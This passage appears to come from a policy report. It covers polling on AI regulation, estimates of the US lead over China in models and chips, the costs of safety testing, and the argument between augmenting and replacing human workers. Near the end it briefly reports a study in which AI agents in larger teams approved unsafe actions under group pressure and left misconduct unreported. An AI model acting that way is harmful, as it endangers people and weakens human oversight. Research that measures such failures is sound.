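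The most direct evidence on the race argument is a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them supported it than opposed it, even when China was mentioned.

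A Change Research poll of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. A majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and to slow China's progress. So voters seem to care about the race, but most don't accept it as a reason for weaker rules.

However, the April question mentions a potential loss of the lead without specifying how large the loss would be or what would follow from it, so voters have to imagine their own values for r and L in the testing decision described earlier. Someone who imagines Chinese chatbots becoming slightly better than American ones may choose stricter rules, but might answer differently if told that China would gain a decisive military advantage. The question also does not specify what the stricter rules would require.

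The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy as well as polling about it, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports large majorities for regulation:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
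| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led safety standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |

As described in the survey, mandatory standards would require companies to guard against extreme risks, including the use of AI to create biological weapons and AI escaping human control. The ban would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. With no regulation, users would be responsible for any illegal activity. Few politicians advocate so little regulation, so the choice between required and voluntary review is a fairer test than the choice that produced the 78% to 8% result.

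None of the choices in the institute's report sets safety directly against falling behind China, so it can't confirm the Change Research finding. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, while national-security testing of the most capable models had 59%. The difference was larger among Democrats (72% and 56%) than among Republicans (72% and 65%). This suggests that the military framing doesn't make testing more popular, even with Republicans. But these were separate questions about policies that may have differed in substance, so the national-security label might not explain the difference.

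The poll also shows how strongly answers can depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban data centres in their area. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, security standards and job protections. The argument that the United States must choose between regulating AI and beating China may likewise persuade people largely because it leaves out options such as rules that both countries accept.

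Both organisations have reason to publish striking results, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its voters from opt-in online panels. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. These problems could plausibly move a result by several points, but are unlikely to explain a 43-point margin. The finding that most American voters want binding safety rules is therefore fairly secure, but it is much less clear how much of America's lead they would give up for those rules.

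### Jobs, bias and extinction

Other researchers have tested messages that leave out international rivalry. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician, and a control group read none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge of technology.

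In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These changes are modest for three-paragraph statements, and a clear majority wanted intervention whichever one they read. An optimistic economic message can weaken demand for government action, but in this experiment it had a smaller effect than a warning about lost jobs.

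The researchers also offered people a choice of petitions. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign one. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one. Most of the support people express in surveys, for AI regulation or anything else, may be similarly unlikely to lead to action.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about the risks of AI, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about human extinction scored lowest on average, below those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

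This does not necessarily conflict with the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People can agree with a statement and still find it a poor reason to sign a petition or contact their representative. The method only ranks messages against each other. Without a control group, Trippenbach and colleagues could not tell whether the best message would make anyone act or the worst would put people off. They want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and they included no messages about China or an AI race.

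Both experiments are relevant to the cognitive framing. Telling people that machines will take jobs appears to increase their demand for rules, at least on questions about employment. Telling them that machines will end humanity seems to motivate them less, although people who design AI systems may react to that message very differently from the general public.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, tried to change how people think about AI itself. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people, including three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The messages in the surveys were about what AI is and how it can reproduce society's biases. One compared AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of biases in its data.

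In a pilot survey of 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute tested five definitions of AI as a process that finds patterns or makes connections in data. People understood AI better after reading one, and the two most effective definitions also made them less likely to describe AI as sentient or conscious. This suggests that a plain one-sentence description can make people less inclined to see AI as a rival mind. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. FrameWorks also didn't ask whether people who stop thinking of AI as a mind want more safety testing or less.

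### Voters and decision-makers

The experiments in this section tested students, paid online participants and members of the public, almost none of whom will ever decide when to release an AI model. None of the experiments randomly assigned officials or executives to read either a race description or a neutral one, so the effect of race language on the people with the most influence over safety remains largely untested.

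Surveys of officials' general attitudes do not show how a particular argument would affect them. When surveyed in 2022 and 2023, local policymakers in the United States expressed a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty about AI, and many felt underprepared to deal with it. Local officials also have little control over how companies develop frontier models.

Decision-makers could be either more or less susceptible to the race framing than voters. An executive who knows how close a competitor is has less need to infer this from a metaphor. But an official may hear the word "race" in briefings for years, from colleagues whose careers depend on acting as if there is one, while a survey participant reads it once. Officials and executives can also use the claim that there is a race to justify their decisions, which survey participants have little reason to do.

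Public opinion may still constrain officials, but perhaps only weakly. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment in June 2025. When voters care little about an issue, officials and organised interests have more freedom to decide it. This could explain how elected officials can cite the race with China as a reason for light regulation even though most voters, when asked to choose, prefer stricter rules. In the June 2026 poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. If they are right, officials who make this argument will risk losing more public support.

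## Measurements of leads, markets and the cost of safety

Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China in AI models at three to eight months. The United States has a far larger lead in chips, but it may not be ahead at all in putting AI to use. These figures give a rough measure of what a developer or country risks by spending an extra month on safety.

### The lead in models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind proprietary ones. For a given open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A model from the American company Anthropic had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best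 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

The size of the lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. News stories written on release day will therefore tend to make the gap look small.

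Most other estimates of the lead are longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. UK AISI, its British counterpart, tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI tracks open-weight models on a general index, and Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, gave an estimate when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports the general view of Western experts.

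| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Best open-weight model on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Volz and Metz | Leading Chinese models, September 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |

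Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's evaluation put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. *How far behind are open models?* also finds a larger gap on private tests, at 8–10 months compared with 4–6 months on public ones, across 17 tests in total.

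Some tests have also become too easy to separate the best models, which the analyst firm RedMonk calls saturation. CAISI found that V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions. But on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Saturation makes percentage gaps especially misleading. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. A percentage does not show how long China would take to catch up or how much the remaining difference matters. CAISI's overall ratings, which combine all its tests, imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task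 are about 12 times V4 Pro's.

The lag also varies by skill. Interconnects called Kimi K3 "a true frontier model", but Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American hacking assessment, while top American models averaged 76.2%. This result is more relevant to concerns about Chinese cyberattacks than a general index is.

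All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true American lead could be longer or shorter than the public one, depending on which side is holding back more.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months on hacking tasks through most of 2025, so its latest figure is an improvement for open-weight models. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one index and forecast that open-weight models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found them 93 days behind on a different index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model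 on the answers of a better one.

### The lead in chips and in using AI

America's lead in chips is much clearer. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than its American rival Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

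However, Chinese companies also use foreign chips. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports shares of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of the year. Epoch AI also finds that trade data is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

America's measured lead in models is only a few months, which is surprising given its large advantage in chips. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) put the American advantage in total computing power at tenfold and estimated that this was worth one to two years. The measured lead may be shorter partly because American chips are spread over many companies and uses. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing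 power and OpenAI 5–10%, and argues that the amount going into a single project is what matters. China could partly catch up by pooling its chips.

*America First*, an essay about slowing AI development, speculates that Chinese progress may depend so heavily on copying American models that it would slow down if American progress did. If so, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. The essay also notes that Chinese researchers have invented techniques that American companies now use.

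Adoption is harder to measure than test scores. Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind America's and trying to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey showed impressive use of AI in the physical world by Chinese firms. China also has an advantage in energy, which data centres need in large amounts. According to TIME, China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010.

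### Could a few months be decisive?

A three-month lead would matter much more if AI took over AI research. If AI systems made progress four times as fast as human researchers, a country three months behind would lack what used to be a year of progress. Alexander describes an extreme case. American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still approaching that point, and China's lead in robots and drones no longer looks impressive.

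IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic instead emphasises locking in a large American lead by 2028 through tighter controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

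But faster research alone would not make the lead decisive. The leader would also have to use its three months to do something the laggard could not copy or undo, such as disabling the laggard's weapons. That requires equipment, trained people and political decisions, all of which may take longer than improving software. The laggard might also steal the leader's model.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it. He applies this to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry but take decades to have their full effect. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the stronger economy partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical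 engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing widely. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in important parts of the electronics industry, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power, but the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

If AI follows this pattern, a three-month gap between the best models matters far less than how many hospitals, factories and government offices can use a reasonably good one. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which is almost the opposite of what Alexander expects, so Ding's theory does not necessarily favour China.

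The main disagreement is over what will limit AI's effects. If the limit is the supply of good ideas, automated research could make a short lead enormously valuable, but if it is the time people and organisations take to change, the laggard has years to catch up. Ding's cases can't rule out the first possibility, because electricity and computers did not carry out the research that improved them. But there is little evidence so far that a lead compounds, since open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

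Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, tries to combine the two views. He argues that the United States and China are in a contest that the first to arrive wins, while other countries can get all the AI they need from open-weight models that catch up within months. These claims seem hard to reconcile. If open-weight models catch up that quickly, the country that is behind in the contest can use them too, and coming first would be decisive only if something stopped it from catching up.

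### Does the leading company take the market?

There are several ways that a small lead in AI could win most of the market, as the economic framing assumes:

- **Scale:** A model costs the same to train however many people use it. If it costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs to recover $10 from each, while a company with 10 million needs to recover $100.
- **Data:** Customers' reactions can help to improve the next model, which attracts more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that companies with proprietary models could gain a clear technical advantage by training directly on user feedback.
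- **Network effects:** A product can become more useful as more people use it. For example, programmers may write more add-ons for the most popular model.
- **Switching costs:** A business that has built its software around one model has to redo and retest some of that work to change supplier.

Scale is clearly important in AI, but network effects are probably weaker than they were for telephones or social media, since a chatbot can answer a customer's question just as well even if all their friends use a different one.

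The supply of proprietary models seems concentrated. Interconnects counts four substantive providers, and ownership of the computing power they need is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Although there are few suppliers, the leader has changed often enough to show that an early lead does not decide the competition. OpenAI's models set the standard for 2023 and 2024 in comparisons by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, while Anthropic's models led Raschka's comparison in December 2026. The best open-weight models came from Meta in mid-2024, DeepSeek in early 2025 and Moonshot in late 2026.

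The price of a given level of ability can also fall sharply within months. On UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, or about 2% as much. These figures use advertised prices, and V4 Pro did worse on long, multi-step attacks. The saving also depends on which model V4 Pro is compared with, since CAISI found that it cost between 53% less and 41% more than a small, cheap OpenAI model of similar ability.

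*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports a smaller discount at the top of the market. It puts the best open-weight model three points behind the leading proprietary one, at 60% of the price.

Some customers still pay more for the best model. Interconnects describes a market in which proprietary models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. A company might therefore use an expensive model to design its software and a cheap one to sort its invoices. Interconnects expects open-weight models to gain more of the repetitive work. When customers divide their work between suppliers, a company with a slight lead is unlikely to win the whole market.

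The leader's reward is therefore probably a series of temporary premiums, not a single permanent prize. The cost of delaying a release then depends on how rivals catch up. If they will match a model on a fixed date three months away, a developer that spends an extra month on testing loses about a third of the time in which it can charge a premium. If they catch up by copying the model after its release, the same month mainly postpones the income. The developer does not lose the market forever in either case, although the phrase "winner-take-all" suggests that it would. But temporary premiums still give developers a reason to rush each new model.

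### What safety work costs

Alexander, who supports AI safety regulation, estimates that the measures its advocates are proposing would reduce the United States' computing advantage over China by about 1–2%. He starts with laws proposed or passed in 2025, which would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

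Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expects the next generation of models to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested about 1% in total. He adds perhaps another 1% for future demands such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

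On Alexander's scale, where a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a 2% increase in costs amounts to about three to six days, which is small even compared with Raschka's 93-day lead.

The estimate depends heavily on how much training costs. If a model costs $2.5 billion to train instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing adds 1%, or 10% after multiplying by ten for complexity and delay. Alexander considers an error of this size, and a 10% increase would shorten the lead by two weeks to a month. He also imagines ten separate rules that each add 10%. Together they would double the cost of training and delay the United States by about four to seven months, which is enough to eliminate the lead under several of the estimates above.

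Testing also takes time, and a company that waits a month for results loses that month whether the tests cost $1 million or $100 million. The table compares several delays with the shortest and longest leads in the earlier table. It assumes that only the United States slows down and that China continues at the same speed.

| Measure | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
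| Training costs 2% more | 3–7% | 1–3% |
| Two-week pause | 15% | 6% |
| One extra month of testing | 32% | 12% |
| Six-month pause | 197% | 75% |

Alexander's conclusion therefore holds for rules about disclosure and testing, and probably for short pauses like OpenAI's in September 2026. It does not hold for a six-month American pause like the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, unless China also paused or depended on American models for its progress. Alexander points out that most people who want a long pause want both countries to join, in which case neither would give up its position.

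Repeated delays can add up in the same way. Suppose a company produces a new model every three months, and each model now needs a month of testing. If the company trains the next model while it tests the current one, every release is a month late but the pace is unchanged. If it waits for the tests to finish before starting the next model, each cycle takes four months, and the company loses three months of progress in a year. How the company organises the work may therefore determine whether a month of testing uses up 12% of an eight-month lead once or more than a third of it every year.

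Some safety measures could protect the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models, and better security would make those models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. Alexander also argues that a small accident could provoke much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes proposals for managing automated AI research. They are meant to have few downsides if the danger proves exaggerated and to avoid putting cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

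Chip exports would probably affect the race much more than any of the safety laws Alexander considers. He cites an estimate that allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power to about twofold. On his scale, a drop from tenfold to twofold shortens the American lead by 8–17 months, compared with a few days for safety testing. Someone who opposes testing rules because of China but supports these sales either relies on a very different estimate or is not mainly worried about the lead.

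UK AISI describes the lead of proprietary models over open-weight ones as time to prepare, because companies can monitor and restrict a proprietary model but cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A lead of four to seven months gives hospitals and banks that long to fix their security before attackers can get similar tools without safeguards. The military framing tends to obscure this benefit, which depends on how far behind open-weight models are, whichever country they come from.

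### Whether the race has a finish line

The United States and China are rivals with comparable models, and each could gain a military advantage from AI. The military framing is accurate on these points, but it is less clear that the two countries are in an arms race. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. The American companies would hardly need to outspend China by this much if they were spending mainly to keep up with it, so competition with one another better explains their spending.

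There may also be no single opponent whose defeat would end the contest. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

A race also needs a finish line, after which the ranking no longer changes. Neither the model rankings nor the market has one yet. Mozilla finds that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models "resets every release cycle", and a company that leads in June may be behind by September. The best candidate is the point at which one developer's AI can improve itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up. Nobody knows how far away that point is, or whether it exists, so a government that hurries towards it cannot tell how much safety work it can safely skip.

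The United States and China may disagree about where AI development leads. Alexander inferred from China's fast-follow strategy that its leaders do not really expect superintelligence, since they would otherwise be alarmed at being one or two years behind. But by September 2026, foreign-policy analysts were telling Volz and Metz that both sides saw the race as decisive. If the analysts are right, China has less reason than it did in 2025 to accept second place, and American officials can rely less on its patience when they decide how long to spend on safety.

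## Studies of AI as a replacement for human thinking

A contest between machines and people has a clearer end point than one between countries. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, does better than a person. The paper calls this the "Replacement Paradigm" and argues that it steers AI development towards replacing people.

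### From imitation to outperformance

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with a testable one. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that this turned intelligence into something to measure, rank and eventually surpass. That overstates Turing's part, since his machine only had to pass for a person. Later milestones did require machines to beat people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016.

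The comparison has since moved from games to paid work. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) quote this definition when explaining why so many workers fear for their jobs. The definition describes automation, which means using AI to do a task in place of a person. A system that doubled a lawyer's output but still needed the lawyer would not qualify as AGI.

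The alternative is augmentation, or using AI to help a person do a task better. This aim is almost as old as imitation. In 1960 the American computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and think in ways that neither could alone. Two years later Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, published a plan for "augmenting human intellect" by giving people better tools for understanding complex problems.

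Kasparov came to a similar view after losing to Deep Blue and promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. But *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) cites his observation that the human partner's role changed as the programs grew stronger. The best programs now probably gain very little from human help. In some tasks, augmentation may be only a stage before replacement, regardless of what the designers intend.

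The names "strong AI" and "weak AI" may have affected how many people pursued each aim. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites a 2005 article in which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson contrasted strong AI, meaning human-level AI, with weak AI, meaning machines that help people. Brynjolfsson finds it unsurprising that strong AI attracted many of the best researchers. However, strong AI was also the harder scientific problem, so ambitious people might have preferred it under any name.

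### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that too much focus on human-like AI could leave most people poor in both money and influence, with no way to recover either. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine that imitates a worker's skill can substitute for the worker. The employer then has less reason to pay well, and more of the gains go to whoever owns the machine.
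2. Knowledge moves from people's heads into software. Employees take their knowledge with them when they quit, which gives them a say in how a company is run. Software belongs to the company, which can copy it or sell it.
3. The owners' wealth brings them political power.
4. Society could still share the income from machines widely. But people whose work nobody needs would be in a weak position to object if the owners later decided to keep it.

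Augmentation avoids the first step, because people who are still needed can still bargain. Brynjolfsson also expects it to create more value. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and bloodletting, but no modern medicine. Most economic growth since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60% of workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

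Researchers, managers and governments nevertheless have reasons to favour automation. A professor who asks students to replicate a human skill in a machine knows that the task is possible, because people already do it. Managers see labour as the largest item in the budget, and can often replace one task at a time without reorganising the business. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Labour costs and taxes would favour automation even without Turing's influence, so changing how researchers describe their goal would solve only part of the problem.

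The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson blame both incentives and ideology. On incentives, they cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A company may do this even if it lowers total output, as long as the owners' share grows by more than the total shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues are more tentative about ideology. They "suspect" that the pursuit of AGI influences which tools companies build, but don't measure how much.

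Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's skill can augment everyone else. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps then gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also let millions of people without that training earn money by driving.

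Their model divides a job into two tasks, one of which requires a scarce skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled worker can earn up to 100 by doing both tasks, while everyone else earns 40 in other work. If a machine takes over the skilled task, any worker can produce 72 after subtracting the cost of the machine and of dividing up the job. If workers are scarce enough to keep what they produce, the unskilled gain 32 each and the skilled lose up to 28. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, workers as a whole are better off and more equal. If everyone already had the skill, the machine would only weaken their bargaining position.

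This is a good reason to doubt that imitating people necessarily makes workers poorer. But the argument depends on workers having a second task that the machine can't do. Digital maps created work for drivers because cars still needed someone to drive them, but a driverless taxi would remove that work too. Brynjolfsson's trap is therefore more plausible for AI that fits OpenAI's definition than for the specialised tools that Agrawal and his co-authors use as examples.

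In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, Gans disputes that anyone can identify in advance which technologies help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans points out that expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people may lower its price. Education can have the same effect, yet few people consider it bad for workers. Gans also finds no clear connection between the market failures that Acemoglu and colleagues describe and the policies they recommend.

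Neither side in this dispute argues about accidents or testing. Brynjolfsson says explicitly that the solution is not to slow down technology. If the cognitive framing affects safety priorities, it more likely does so by influencing what developers choose to measure.

### Testing AI alone and with people

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Its score is the share of projects in which evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

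This is useful evidence of how quickly AI is becoming able to work alone. It does not show whether a freelancer using the same agent would do better than the freelancer or the agent alone, or whether a client would notice the faults in the other 59% of projects. A developer that wants a higher score also has no reason to work on either problem.

The researcher Andreas Haupt, quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues that developers who benchmark AI on human tasks will improve it at those tasks, and not at working with people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve problems together. Such a test could report both the minutes of human time and the amount of computing a team used, which would show what each adds.

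Kulveit and colleagues list abilities that tests of AI systems working alone rarely reward, including asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and giving explanations that help a colleague find a mistake. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making an AI system more accurate can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find the system's errors harder to predict.

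As a first test, they suggest giving programmers real bugs from open-source software. Some programmers would work alone and others with AI, either simultaneously or in turns, and the AI would also work alone. The researchers would measure how many bugs were fixed, how often people wrongly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions, and how well they programmed afterwards without it. The last two measures matter most for safety because they show whether people can supervise the AI and whether they are becoming dependent on it.

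The main drawback of testing AI with human participants is cost. Recruiting them is also slow, and results vary with their skill. AI simulations of people would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that these probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue, and recommend them only for early screening. They also want to keep tests of AI on its own, which are quick and are necessary for systems such as driverless cars.

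Safety researchers already measure what a person and an AI can do together when they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

Tests of AI working alone may not have steered it as far towards replacing people as critics of these tests fear. Kulveit and colleagues report that in Anthropic's data on how people use its models, the share of tasks classified as augmentation rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. People can use a system as an assistant even if its developer trained it to work alone, though it may not be a good one.

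In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations using AI on problems from their own jobs, for 115 hours in total. The professionals used 66% of the AI's contributions unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. The researchers then asked AI models to predict what the professionals would do with each contribution. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, where 100% is perfect.

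The models also tended to overestimate how well the collaboration had gone. GPT-6's estimates correlated with the professionals' own ratings at only 0.38, and Gemini's at 0.08. Over 80% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation to predict. Even so, an assistant that can't predict when an expert is likely to reject its work has no basis for deciding when to stop and ask.

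Tests of AI agents working in groups have found a more direct safety problem. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes 240 tasks based on sources such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases. The leading models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. But in larger teams, group pressure led to more unsafe approvals, and agents left misconduct unreported because they had not inspected everything. A developer that tested each model separately could miss both failures.

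### What a human partner adds

Most research on people and AI working together used to involve fairly simple systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments, most of them on AI that classified or predicted things. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Pairs tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

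In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and read the studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the pair did better.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
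| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average pair did better than about 70% of people working alone. Pairs look worse against the better partner in the 2026 analysis than in the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap, so the analyses don't show that teamwork has deteriorated.

The second comparison in 2026 uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The effects varied greatly between experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so the newest models are probably underrepresented.

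Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more from AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as hypotheses for future experiments, because the studies differed in many other ways. But the second pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from people accepting the AI's good answers, which is little help when the person is there to catch its mistakes.

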